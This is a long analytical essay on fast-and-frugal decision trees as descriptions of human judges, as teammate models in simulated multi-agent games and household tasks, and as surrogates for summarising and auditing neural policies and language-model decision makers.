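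When cues are correlated, a tree that fits a person's decisions well is only weak evidence of how the person makes them. Suppose a magistrate always considers the views of the police, the previous bench and the prosecution, and follows the majority. In 85 of 100 hearings, all three agree. In the other 15, one disagrees with the other two, and each is the odd one out five times. A tree with the single question "does the prosecution want conditions or custody?" then gives the magistrate's decision in 95 of the 100 hearings, even though the magistrate always considers all three views. Testing the tree on new hearings guards against overfitting, but the tree would do about as well there because the cues would be correlated in the same way.

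Researchers have also been misled in the other direction. Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues recount that weighted sums predicted doctors' judgements very well in decades of studies, and that adding non-linear elements helped only slightly. Some researchers concluded that doctors did weigh and add, while others remained sceptical. If it was too quick to infer this from good predictions, it is also too quick to infer that magistrates follow a tree from how well a tree predicts their decisions. Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues, who favour heuristics, grant that the evidence that professionals use them was only indirect, as it showed that professionals' behaviour often agrees with the heuristics' predictions. Harries and Dhami (2000), in *On the descriptive validity and prescriptive utility of fast and frugal models*, had warned that these might be "smart heuristics that make researchers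 look simple".

Defenders also argue that a tree is a more plausible description because it demands less mental effort. Critics reply that practised people can combine several pieces of information with little effort. Leiser and Schatzberg cite a review by Bröder and Ben Newell, which found that searching for information takes most of the effort and that researchers may have overestimated the effort of combining it. This argument therefore favours the tree mostly when information is hard to get. It applies less to a magistrate, who hears the whole case in court whether or not the first fact has settled the matter.

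Experts disagree about which models are process models. For *A framework for building cognitive process models*, Jarecki, Tan and Jenny (2020) asked 62 researchers to classify 116 models. The researchers' agreement was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, far below the usual benchmark of 0.60. Jarecki and colleagues propose that a process model must, among other things, have intermediate stages between input and output and make testable predictions about them. A fast-and-frugal tree can meet these conditions because it implies which cue a person checks next, when the person stops, and which decisions take longest.

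Response times are one way to test such predictions. Hertwig, Fischbacher and Bruhin (2012), in *Simple Heuristics in a Social Game*, studied a bargaining game in which one player chooses between two ways of dividing money and the other accepts or rejects the choice. For example, the first player might keep 8 and offer 2 when an equal split of 5 each was available. If the second player rejects the choice, both get nothing. The researchers wrote trees for four types of second player, who differ in what they consider. Someone who decides at the first question should answer faster than someone who goes on to a third.

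Hertwig and colleagues also predicted response times from a rival model, in which a player dislikes unequal payoffs and ignores the option the other player turned down. The observed times suggested that a substantial proportion of players considered several things one after another, as the trees imply. This is better evidence than a match between decisions, but it isn't conclusive. Cases that leave a tree early are often clear-cut, and someone who weighs everything may also decide those quickly.

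Researchers can also record which information people look up, for example by hiding each cue behind a box on a screen. People who follow a tree should open the boxes in its order and stop at the first exit, while people who use Franklin's rule should open them all. Tan, Luan, Gonzalez and colleagues (2018), in *Testing error-management predictions in forgiveness decisions*, applied process tracing of this general kind to forgiveness. According to Jarecki and colleagues, both the tree and Franklin's rule predicted the choices well but the search for information poorly. The priority heuristic, a simple rule for choosing between gambles, also predicted choices well but not the process behind them.

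These failures count against the trees as process models, but search data have limits too. A person may open a box out of curiosity and then ignore what is in it, especially if opening it is free. Someone who never opened a box can't have used its contents, so search records are better evidence that a person didn't weigh all the cues than that a person did.

Verbal reports are another source of evidence. In *General practitioners' reasoning when considering the diagnosis heart failure* (2005), Skånér, Backlund and colleagues asked 15 doctors to think aloud about patients who might have heart failure. Such reports can reveal that a doctor considered a cue and dismissed it, which a list of diagnoses would not show. But having to talk may change how people think, and they may leave out steps that have become automatic. Reports given afterwards are even less reliable, because people often have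 poor insight into what influenced them. Leiser and Schatzberg wanted to compare their models with the traffic judges' own explanations, but both judges declined to discuss how they decided.

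## Trees as models of teammates and opponents in simulated teams

Researchers who study simulated agents can write the agents' rules, record what they do and check how well a tree learned from the record predicts the next action. Hasra Dodampegama and Mohan Sridharan, computer scientists first at Birmingham and later at Edinburgh, build fast-and-frugal trees this way so that an agent can predict what its teammates and opponents will do next and use those predictions to plan its own actions.

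In ad hoc teamwork, an agent has to cooperate with others it has never worked with, without agreeing on a plan beforehand. After an earthquake, for example, robots and rescuers from different organisations may have to start work together at once. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) divides the problem into four tasks: representing what the agent knows, modelling its teammates, choosing its actions, and adapting when the teammates or the goals change.

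Most recent systems learn from long records of earlier games, often with neural networks. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2022), in *Knowledge-based and Data-driven Reasoning and Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, object that such records are often unavailable, and that the resulting models are opaque and hard to revise when a team changes. They chose fast-and-frugal trees because a short tree needs few examples and a program can quickly adjust or replace it. They preferred the trees to a form of linear regression that favours equal weights after testing both on new examples, but they give no figures for the comparison.

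### One tree for each action

Their first test was Fort Attack, a simulated game in which three guards defend a fort against three attackers. At each step, an agent can do nothing, move in one of four directions, turn clockwise or anticlockwise, or shoot an opponent within range, for a total of eight actions. A game ends when one side loses all its members, an attacker reaches the fort, or the guards hold out long enough. One guard is the ad hoc agent, which has to predict the actions of the other five players.

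Two agents with the same role, guard or attacker, can play it quite differently, so Dodampegama and Sridharan wrote two simple policies for each role. In one pair of policies, the guards stay close to the fort and shoot while the attackers spread out and approach. In the other, both sides spread out and shoot. From a few games, they recorded 10,000 examples of what an agent did in a given situation and built a model of each of the four types of agent.

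1. Choose the attributes that may affect behaviour. There are 39 of them, including every player's position, orientation and distance from the fort, the number of attackers already eliminated, and the agent's own previous action.
2. For each action, learn a fast-and-frugal tree that predicts whether the agent will take it.
3. Learn one more decision tree, which takes the yes-or-no answers of the first trees and predicts a single action.

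Two invented trees illustrate how these attributes can be combined. The first predicts whether a guard will shoot. If the nearest attacker is more than half the field away from the fort, the answer is no. Otherwise, if the guard shot at the previous step, the answer is yes. If it did not, the answer is yes only if the guard is facing away from the fort. The second tree predicts whether an attacker will move towards the fort. If it did so at the previous step, the answer is yes. Otherwise, the answer is yes only if at least one other attacker has been eliminated.

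The extra tree in step 3 is necessary because a fast-and-frugal tree decides between only two options. For a guard, the trees for shooting and turning clockwise might both output yes, or all eight trees might output no. Only eight of the 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of outputs contain exactly one yes, so the extra tree is needed to determine which action to predict in all the others.

### From a prediction to a move

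A logic program, not the trees, chooses the ad hoc agent's own actions, using rules such as "an agent can only shoot others within its range". The program also contains default assumptions, such as that attackers usually spread out, which it can withdraw if the attackers do something else. At each step, the ad hoc agent predicts the other players' actions, simulates the result, and works out which parts of the field need attention. It then sets a goal, such as shooting a particular attacker or covering an unguarded area, and the logic program finds a sequence of actions that achieves it.

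The ad hoc agent isn't told which type each of the other players belongs to, so it has to find out during the game. The simplest method is to count how often each model has predicted a player's actions correctly. If one model's accuracy stays above a threshold, the agent keeps using that model. If every model's accuracy falls below the threshold, the agent may need to learn a new one.

Dodampegama and Sridharan (2023), in *Knowledge-based Reasoning and Learning under Partial Observability in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, replaced this count with a graded score. Each model starts with 100 points for each player. When it predicts the wrong action, it loses

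|difference in position| + |difference in orientation| / 10,

where the differences are between where the player ended up and where the model would have put it. A model that is wrong by two units of position loses two points, while one that is wrong only by five units of orientation loses half a point. The agent uses whichever model has the most points left. It can also revise a model by changing the parameters of its trees.

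A graded score makes sense for a stranger who matches none of the models exactly, because a near miss is still informative. But the published formula has an important gap for a game about shooting. A model that predicts "do nothing" loses no points when the player shoots, because shooting changes neither the player's position nor their orientation.

### Results in Fort Attack

On new examples from the four hand-written policies, the models predicted the right action this often:

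| Type of agent | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Guard, type 1 | 85.5% |
| Guard, type 2 | 60.0% |
| Attacker, type 1 | 86.9% |
| Attacker, type 2 | 85.2% |

Like the figures for magistrates and doctors, these figures measure fidelity, and they need a baseline. Picking one of eight actions at random, which would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, is too easy to beat. If a type 2 guard shoots at 60 per cent of its steps, a model that always predicts "shoot" would do as well as the trees. Predicting that a player will repeat its last action might do better still, because an attacker crossing the field makes the same move many times in a row. Dodampegama and Sridharan don't report how accurate either rule would be, so we can't tell how much the trees improve on them.

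Predicting a whole game is also harder than predicting a single player. If each of the five predictions were right 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would be right at only 44 per cent of the steps. This may not matter much if the errors mostly concern players on the far side of the field.

The more interesting test used four policies that came with the game, which neural networks had learned from many examples. The ad hoc agent had never observed these policies, although some resemble the hand-written ones. For three of the four, replacing one of the usual guards with the ad hoc agent significantly increased the guards' share of wins. The fourth policy is the hardest for the guards, because some attackers draw them away from the fort while others wait for a chance to slip in. With this policy, the guards' share of wins rose from 7 to 16 per cent.

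Each of these percentages comes from 100 games, so the guards' wins rose from seven to 16. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 20. The result is encouraging but fragile, and the guards still lost 84 games out of 100.

AIhub's *Back to the future* (2023), the researchers' plain-language account, describes a game in which prediction seems to have helped. One attacker approached the fort while staying just outside another guard's shooting range, and the ad hoc agent stopped it. But a single game can't show whether the trees were responsible, because an agent with good rules for covering gaps might have gone to the same place without predicting anything.

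The same doubt applies to the comparison with GPL, a neural network for ad hoc teamwork. The ad hoc agent's shots eliminated an attacker more often than GPL's under three of the four policies, and about equally often under the hardest. GPL trained for 9.6 million steps, while the trees learned from 10,000 examples. But GPL had to learn from experience that distant targets are out of range, whereas the researchers gave the ad hoc agent this fact as a rule. They themselves attribute its accurate shooting to reasoning about when to shoot. They also took GPL's figures from its publication instead of running both systems together. Accurate shooting also isn't the same as good defence, since a guard that fires only once, at close range, can have a perfect score and still lose the fort.

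### Switching models and hidden attackers

In the 2023 experiments, each of the other players followed a randomly chosen policy, so the ad hoc agent's two teammates might behave quite differently from each other. The table shows the percentage of games the guards won with each of three ways of handling the models.

| Other players' policies | Fixed models | Switching, same penalty for every error | Switching, graded score |
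|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 63 | 68 | 73 |
| Built-in, not seen before | 47 | 45 | 55 |

The graded score did best in both rows, and switching with a uniform penalty didn't help against unfamiliar policies, which fits the argument for counting near misses. But the evidence is limited. With 150 games in each condition, an ordinary comparison of two percentages gives *p* = 0.06 for the rise from 63% to 73% and *p* = 0.17 for the rise from 47% to 55%. The version with fixed models also couldn't revise its trees, so some of the gain may come from revision rather than switching.

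Dodampegama and Sridharan then added a forest to the field. Attackers in the forest were invisible to the other two guards but visible to the ad hoc agent, which could warn a guard if a hidden attacker was within that guard's range. Warnings raised the guards' wins from 58 to 73 per cent when the other players followed one hand-written policy, and from 8 to 19 per cent when they followed the other. The warnings made little difference with the four built-in policies.

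| Built-in policy | Wins without warnings | Wins with warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 220: guards stand in front of the fort and shoot constantly | 85% | 79% |
| 650: guards try to block the fort | 41% | 42% |
| 1240: guards spread out | 43% | 46% |
| 1600: attackers lure the guards away | 17% | 18% |

The averages are 46.5 per cent without warnings and 46.25 per cent with them. The researchers point out that hidden attackers matter less under policy 220, because the guards shoot constantly anyway. That may explain the drop in the first row, but not why the gains in the other three are so small. Guards can ignore warnings, and perhaps the built-in guards often did. The experiment tests communication, and both versions of the ad hoc agent had the trees, so it provides no evidence about the trees themselves.

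### Simulated football

The clearest evidence that the trees help comes from Half Field Offense, a simulated football game played in one half of the pitch. The attackers try to score before the defenders capture the ball, the ball leaves the field, or 500 steps pass. The small version has two attackers against two defenders, including the goalkeeper, and the full version has four against five. The ad hoc agent is one of the attackers, and its teammates come from five teams that entered the 2013 RoboCup simulation competition, so they were not designed to be easy for a tree to describe.

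Dodampegama and Sridharan learned the models from 300 games for each type of player. They couldn't observe the players' actions, so they had to infer them from how the positions changed. The models were right between 70 and 83 per cent of the time in the small version, depending on the team, and between 66 and 86 per cent in the full version.

This time they also tested the logic program without trees. The next table shows how often the attacking side scored, along with the results of PPAS and PLASTIC, two rival systems that learn mainly from data.

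| Version | Logic only | Logic and trees | PPAS | PLASTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2 | 67% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 against 5 | 26% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

Adding the trees raised the scoring rate by 12 percentage points in the small version and by four in the full one. With 1,000 games in each condition, the first gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the second is barely statistically significant. The trees are useful, at least in this game, even though for most teams they mispredict a fifth to a third of the actions.

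But most of the improvement over the rivals comes from the logic program. In the full version, it beats both by six points without any predictions, and the trees add another four. The comparison with the rivals is again indirect, because their figures come from earlier publications. The rivals needed a few hundred thousand training examples, far more than the trees, but had no hand-written rules about when a shot at goal is worth trying.

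When players had a limited viewing angle, the side with the ad hoc agent scored in 71 per cent of the small games, while the original teams scored in 76 per cent. The researchers call this difference not significant, which may be right if the second figure comes from fewer games. If each figure comes from 1,000 games, chance would produce a five-point gap only about once in 100 experiments. In the full version the figures were 18 and 20 per cent, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even so, doing nearly as well as a practised team is a good result for a side with a newcomer.

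None of these experiments shows that the trees have to be fast-and-frugal. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2026) mention in *Collaborate and explain on-the-fly* that one form of PLASTIC had already used decision trees to model each type of teammate. An ordinary branching tree or a regression might have predicted the footballers just as well from the same 300 games. This would be easy to test by replacing the trees and leaving the logic program unchanged.

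### A household with a simulated person

In *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025) moved from games to household tasks. They used VirtualHome, a three-dimensional simulation in which agents prepare breakfast, set up a desk for work or get ready for guests. Each agent knows where the others are and what has changed, but the agents don't communicate, so if two decide to fetch the same object, one wastes its effort.

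As in Fort Attack, the models have one tree for each action. One of the published trees predicts whether the person will pick up a book. The attributes include the person's last two actions, their position, what they are holding, and whether it is a weekday or guests are coming. Dodampegama and Sridharan built the first versions from only 1,000 records of actions and situations, and designed them to avoid false positives. That seems sensible because if the ad hoc agent wrongly expects the person to fetch the milk, it may not fetch the milk itself, and then nobody does.

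The system also has a new component in which a language model, GPT-4o mini, predicts the next household task and a simple program checks the prediction against past experience. The ad hoc agent can then fetch things for the current and next tasks on one trip. In one case it went to the bedroom for a board game and picked up wine from the cellar on the way.

The researchers ran 100 household routines with the complete system and with parts removed. The complete system took 26.8 steps on average, and the table gives the other results as multiples of the complete system's figures.

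| Version | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Without the trees | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Without the language model | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Without either | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Language model chooses every action | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Removing the trees thus adds about 10 per cent to the number of steps, or fewer than three steps in a typical routine. Removing the predictions of future tasks adds about three times as much. In one published example, the trees made a larger difference. The team finished in 28 steps with them and 34 without them, an increase of 21 per cent, or about twice the average. It needed the extra steps because the ad hoc agent and the person kept reaching for the same things, first a cupcake, then a candy bar, then some cutlets.

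The last row is weak evidence against leaving everything to a language model. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and its mistakes included moving to non-adjacent places, which the instructions forbade. Newer and larger models might make such mistakes less often.

Larger teams were also faster. Teams of a person and two ad hoc agents needed 0.8 times as many steps as teams with one agent, and teams with three agents needed 0.7 times as many. Perfectly divided work would give 0.67 and 0.5. The researchers didn't repeat this test without the trees, so the results don't show whether predicting teammates becomes more valuable as the team grows, as one might expect.

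The main weakness of the household study is that the "person" was a logic program. It had preferences that the ad hoc agent had to discover, such as making toast before preparing the cereal, but it did not try to predict the ad hoc agent's actions. A real person who saw a robot reaching for the cupcake would probably take something else, and might do so even if the robot made no predictions, so the trees could save fewer steps than they did in the simulation. Real people also forget things, get interrupted and change their minds, so a model learned from 1,000 records would probably predict them less well.

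Dodampegama and Sridharan say that tests with real people would have been infeasible because statistically significant results required many trials, but their own figures make this less convincing. A routine took 361 seconds on average, excluding planning time. Running 100 routines with each of the first four versions in the table would take about 47 hours, or one hour from each of 47 volunteers. Planning and practice with the simulation would add to this, but Keller and colleagues managed to train 186 people on the checkpoint task.

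### Can anyone inspect a stack of trees?

A single tree from these models is easy to read, and anyone can judge whether the questions that lead to "the person will pick up the book" make sense. The whole model is harder to check. For one prediction in Fort Attack, a reader has to work through up to eight trees and then the tree that combines their answers. If each of the eight takes two questions on average, that is 16 questions before the last tree. There are four types of player, so a complete set has up to 36 trees.

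Tracing a prediction through the stack of trees is still far easier than tracing a neural network, and a patient person could do it on paper. But the stack loses one of the main attractions of a fast-and-frugal tree, which is that a single answer can decide the outcome. When the trees for "shoot" and "turn clockwise" both output yes, the reason the model predicts shooting is only in the combining tree, which is not fast-and-frugal in the usual sense because it chooses among eight actions. The number of trees may also grow quickly in a house. If each object needs its own tree, as the book does, 20 objects require 20 trees just for picking things up.

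A model that changes during use is also harder to inspect. The ad hoc agent may switch to another set of trees or alter their cut-offs during a task, so a reader who checked the trees beforehand may not have seen the ones that led to a particular mistake. Saving every version would solve this, and short trees take up very little space.

Dodampegama and Sridharan expect people to ask the system about its decisions rather than read the trees directly. In one Fort Attack example, someone asks why the ad hoc agent didn't move to a certain square, and the system answers that the move would have put the attacker out of range. The logic program produces such answers by finding the rules, or axioms, that applied at that step. In *Explanation and Knowledge Acquisition in Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Dodampegama and Sridharan tested this ability in both Fort Attack and football. The answers support the claim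 that the logic program is transparent, but not that the trees are.

The trees are used to predict what somebody else will do. Dodampegama and Sridharan report in *Explainable Reasoning and Learning in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026) that the trees correctly predicted the simulated person's actions 85 per cent of the time. They also posed 32 questions of four kinds and compared the facts in each answer with the facts a complete answer should contain.

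| Question | Share of stated facts that belonged in the answer | Share of required facts that the answer stated |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you do that? | 100% | 100% |
| Why didn't you do something else? | 89% | 99% |
| Why did you believe that? | 88% | 94% |
| What will happen, or what would happen if...? | 100% | 78% |

The program draws the first three kinds of answer from the axioms. For the last kind, it simulates the next few steps and reports the branches of the tree that led to its prediction. Answers of this last kind contained no errors but left out 22 per cent of what they should have included, more than any other kind. The exact figures mean little because there were so few questions. They measure whether the program retrieved the right facts, and no user had to understand or use the answers.

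The agent's answers can also cite motives that the tree does not represent. In one published example, the ad hoc agent is asked why it expects the person to pick up a water glass, and it replies that the person wants to bring the glass to the table. But the attributes listed for these trees are things like the person's last two actions, distance from the kitchen table and the number of objects on it, and none describes what the person wants. The prediction may rest on the fact that someone who has just done certain things in a certain place usually picks up the glass next, which the answer presents as a motive. If the prediction is wrong, a user given that motive will look for the mistake in the wrong place. An answer that named the cues would sound less natural, but the user could check each one against what the person had done.

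## Small trees as summaries of trained policies and language models

Researchers can summarise a neural network that has learned to play a game or decide refund claims by running it on many cases, recording its decisions and fitting a small tree to them. They call this distillation and the tree a surrogate. The tree gives people a list of questions they can read, which the network does not contain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, among the early methods for extracting trees from neural networks.

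Researchers fit the tree using the policy's actions as the correct answers. They then measure the tree's fidelity to the policy on held-out records, much as psychologists do with trees that model magistrates' decisions. Unlike psychologists studying magistrates, these researchers can run a trained policy on any case, thousands of times if necessary.

A tree that has to act in place of a policy needs more training data than the policy's own records. If a driving policy always keeps to the middle of the road, for example, its records contain no examples of how to get back from the verge, so a tree fitted to them has no examples to follow if it drifts there. An imitation method called DAgger therefore lets the tree act, labels the situations it reaches with the actions the original policy would have taken, adds these to the data and fits the tree again. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama refined this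 method in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). Their version, VIPER, gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would do the most harm.

VIPER's trees were meant to replace the network, because a computer can check the safety of a tree more easily than that of a network. They could choose different moves from the network as long as they played well, but a tree meant to describe the network has to choose the same moves, including the bad ones. Fidelity is also a poor guide to safety, because a tree could copy 99 per cent of a driver's actions and still crash if the other 1 per cent included the emergency stops.

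Distilled trees are often much larger than fast-and-frugal ones. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) distils a controller that switches connections in an electricity grid into a tree with 100 end points and up to 18 questions in a row. The tree matches the controller's choice in 78.3 per cent of test states. A random forest with about 190,000 nodes matches only 63.3 per cent, so a larger model doesn't always imitate the controller better. Dmitruka and Freivalds add that a few checks leading to two switching actions express the controller's dominant behaviour. If so, always guessing the more common of the two actions might match many of its choices.

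People must also be able to read the tree. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) tested this by showing people a distilled tree and situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, then asking which action the tree would choose. A good score shows that people can follow the tree, but not that they can predict the original policy, which may act differently.

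### From a tree's path to a verbal explanation

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, used a language model to read the tree. Their main test was a simulated search-and-rescue task in which an engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic treats the victims. Both move through 20 rooms on a grid. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) had already described this layout. An agent may explore every room before helping anyone, help as soon as it finds rubble or a victim, or walk a fixed route and ignore both.

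For each action, a program follows the distilled tree from the first question to the end point and writes out each answer. The language model uses this path and a description of the task to explain the action. Suppose the engineer walks east, which could mean exploring or going to clear rubble. If every question on the path concerns unexplored rooms, the engineer is probably exploring.

An expert scored the explanations by hand, for 20 situations of each kind. When the agent was exploring but its move was ambiguous, GPT-4 named the right strategy in 90 per cent of cases if given the path. It never did so if given a sample of the agent's past actions instead, or neither, because it described the agent as on its way to help. Even with the path, it named the agent's specific goal in only 35 per cent of these cases.

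Zhang and colleagues used hand-written policies so that they would know the right explanations. This makes the scoring reliable, but such policies may also be easier to describe with a tree than trained networks are.

In a study with 29 participants, people predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with an explanation based on the path as with none. At that ratio, someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right 80 per cent of the time. Participants did about as well with these explanations as with ones written by an expert.

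The odds were also 14 times as high as with explanations based on past actions, and 18 times as high as with the path written out mechanically. Together, these ratios suggest that both alternatives were worse than no explanation. The result for the written-out path counts against the view that a tree needs no further explanation, although a path through a deep tree is harder to read than three short questions.

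The language model can also introduce mistakes. Explanations based on the path contained far fewer hallucinations, or invented statements, but participants couldn't reliably spot those that remained. They also didn't prefer the path-based explanations to those based on past actions, which had been much less useful to them. In interviews, some said that an explanation that didn't fit this agent could still be true of another. The tree may therefore misdescribe the policy, the language model may misdescribe the tree, and asking users whether they like an explanation won't reveal either error.

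### Programs that describe play at rock-paper-scissors

A surrogate can also be a short program. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared people with four language models at repeated rock-paper-scissors. The opponents were 15 bots of varying complexity, all with habits that a player could in principle learn to exploit. The data contain 129,087 choices by 411 people and 90,000 by each language model.

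The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on those that score best. A program scored well if its code was simple and it gave high probabilities to the moves players made in data not used to fit it. The resulting programs were readable, and they predicted moves better than a standard type of model from behavioural game theory and at least as well as a neural network.

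Many programs of different complexity predicted almost equally well, so Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues chose the simplest one whose score was within 0.005 of the best, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.333. The program that predicts people's moves counts how often the bot opponent has played each move. If the opponent mostly plays rock, the program favours paper. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash count which move the opponent makes after each of its previous moves, so they can detect, for example, that it usually plays rock after scissors. The program for GPT-5.1 keeps an even larger table of counts. The three language models won more often than people did and detected the bots' patterns sooner.

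Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues stress that the programs are hypotheses about how the players choose. These hypotheses have some support, because even after refitting, the program for people predicted the language models' moves less well than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs did worse than it on people's moves. But the program for people describes an average of 411 individuals, while each of the others describes one system. If some people track one pattern and some another, a simple count may fit the group best without describing anyone in it.

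A fast-and-frugal tree would be a poor choice for this game, which has three possible moves and depends on a long history. It is much better suited to decisions such as approving or refusing a request.

### Language models in an assigned role

A written prompt usually defines a language model's role, including whom it works for, what information it has and which decisions it may make. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fitted a fast-and-frugal tree with several cues to a language model's decisions in such a role. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) proposes using language models to test a theory of simple heuristics, but its example is take-the-best rather than a fast-and-frugal tree.

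The closest work is probably *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), in which a language model supervisor reads reports and decides how to recover from problems, and a tree gradually learns to answer in its place. The rules start short, and the program adds a question only when the supervisor gives an answer that contradicts an existing rule. Once the supervisor has confirmed a rule in more than one episode, the tree may use it without consulting the supervisor, which still handles all other cases. The tree can be printed, and its rules read like ones a person might have written because their cut-offs come from the supervisor's instructions.

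Other researchers have fitted different kinds of model. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (2026) describes a surrogate that revealed biases and inaccuracies in a language model's medical predictions. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) fitted a weighted sum to language models' choices between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For the drugs, the goal was to improve patients' outcomes over five years, and the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability.

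The weighted sum predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on new problems. The language models also had to name the attribute that mattered most, and their answers matched the weighted sum's most influential attribute only 61 per cent of the time. Where they differed, either could be wrong, because the weighted sum is also only a model. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that when language models are used to explain human choices, predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it and identifying what produced it are separate claims that need separate evidence.

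*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted compact rules to small language models trained for tasks such as detecting spam or toxic comments. The rules use words read out from the model's internal activity, whether or not those words occur in the text. On six two-class tasks, always guessing the model's more common answer matched 50 to 57 per cent of its decisions. A rule with one variable, which amounts to a fast-and-frugal tree with a single cue, matched 76.7 per cent on average, and a weighted sum of 16 variables matched 88.8 per cent.

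Those classifiers were correct 85.5 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the task. An answer key would therefore match their decisions equally often without predicting any of their mistakes. Gao and colleagues looked separately at 281 cases that the classifiers got wrong, and their rules reproduced only 66.2 per cent of those decisions. They also refitted the weights to the correct answers instead of the classifiers' answers, keeping the same variables, and average fidelity hardly changed, at 88.7 per cent. Much of the agreement thus arose because the rules and the classifiers were both good at the task.

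### What a high fidelity can hide

In an invented example, a company uses a language model as a purchasing assistant, and it approves 900 of 1,000 requests. A tree fitted to earlier requests matches 960 of these decisions. Always guessing "approve" would match 900, so the tree improves on that by only 60 decisions out of a possible 100.

Where the errors occur also matters. Suppose the tree refuses 80 of the 100 requests that the assistant refused, and 20 that the assistant approved. The tree is right about the assistant 98 per cent of the time when it answers "approve", but only 80 per cent of the time when it answers "refuse". *ReasonX* (2026) defines fidelity separately for each end point of a surrogate tree, which shows such differences.

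Now suppose the assistant approves everything from one favoured supplier. This supplier made 20 of the 1,000 requests, and the assistant would have refused five of those 20 if they had come from anyone else. A tree with no question about the supplier gets those five wrong and loses only half a percentage point of fidelity.

The tree-building algorithm may well leave the supplier out. The ifan algorithm ranks cues by balanced accuracy, and "comes from this supplier" applies to 2 per cent of the approvals and none of the refusals. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 51 per cent, so it would be unlikely to be among the four cues the tree uses. The max algorithm would rank it at or near the top, since the assistant approved all 20 of the supplier's requests. But if there are 50 suppliers with 20 requests each, and every request has a 90 per cent chance of approval, about six suppliers will have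 a perfect record by chance, and the max algorithm can't distinguish them from the favoured supplier.

An experiment can reveal the assistant's preference for one supplier. The company resubmits the 100 refused requests, changing only the supplier's name, and the assistant approves all 100 under the favoured supplier's name. Trying every supplier takes about 5,000 requests, which is easy with a language model but not feasible with a human purchasing manager. If the supplier noticed the preference and its share of requests grew from 2 to 20 per cent, the assistant would wrongly approve about 50 in every 1,000 requests instead of five.

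*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find hidden flaws in medical prediction models. Each of 24 models had one planted flaw, such as a risk that was too low for one group of patients. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written to look for these kinds of flaws found all 24. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems, and 60 per cent of the 1,089 reports that could be checked failed the check, mostly because the effects were too small.

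GPT-6 Astra's descriptions of the models accounted for 97.6 per cent of the variation in their outputs, but had a median of 128 terms. Liu and Yang point out that no clinician could take in such a description at a glance. A short tree is easy to take in but has to leave something out, and a rare flaw is likely to be among the first things it omits. It therefore makes sense to use a tree to summarise the assistant's usual behaviour and to search for suspected flaws directly.

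### Changing the inputs, the prompt and the model

A tree can also miss an influence that lies outside the request. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that decide refund, warranty and claim requests under a written policy. The models also see three similar past cases. In one example, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rented flat runs out after ten minutes. With no past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in three of six runs. With three weaker past cases marked "deny", it approved the request in none, and with the same cases marked "approve", in all six. One reason it then gave was that the hot water counted as an amenity that didn't work, with no mention of the past decisions.

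Across 65 borderline requests, changing the past decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. The facts of the past cases mattered too. With the decisions removed, DeepSeek approved 58.5 per cent of requests shown beside weak past cases and 34.6 per cent of those shown beside strong ones, presumably because a request looks better next to a weak case. A tree whose cues all describe the current request could not represent either effect.

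Repeated runs are necessary because a language model may decide the same request differently each time. Suppose the purchasing assistant is consistent on 950 requests and approves or rejects the other 50 at random, with equal probability. No fixed rule can then be expected to match more than 975 of its decisions, so a tree that matches 960 is only 15 below the limit. A few runs aren't enough to find the unstable cases. Yao and colleagues chose their 65 requests because DeepSeek had approved each of them in one, two or three of four runs. In 34 further runs, only 24 of the 65 had an approval rate between 25 and 75 per cent.

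The way a prompt presents a choice can change a language model's decision. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models choices between gambles, repeating each version ten times. Conversational models often changed their choice when the options came in a different order or when the prompt described gains as losses. Models trained for mathematical reasoning were much more consistent. Asking for an explanation also changed some decisions, especially those of conversational models. An auditor who asks the assistant for reasons may therefore see slightly different behaviour from what the company sees in daily use.

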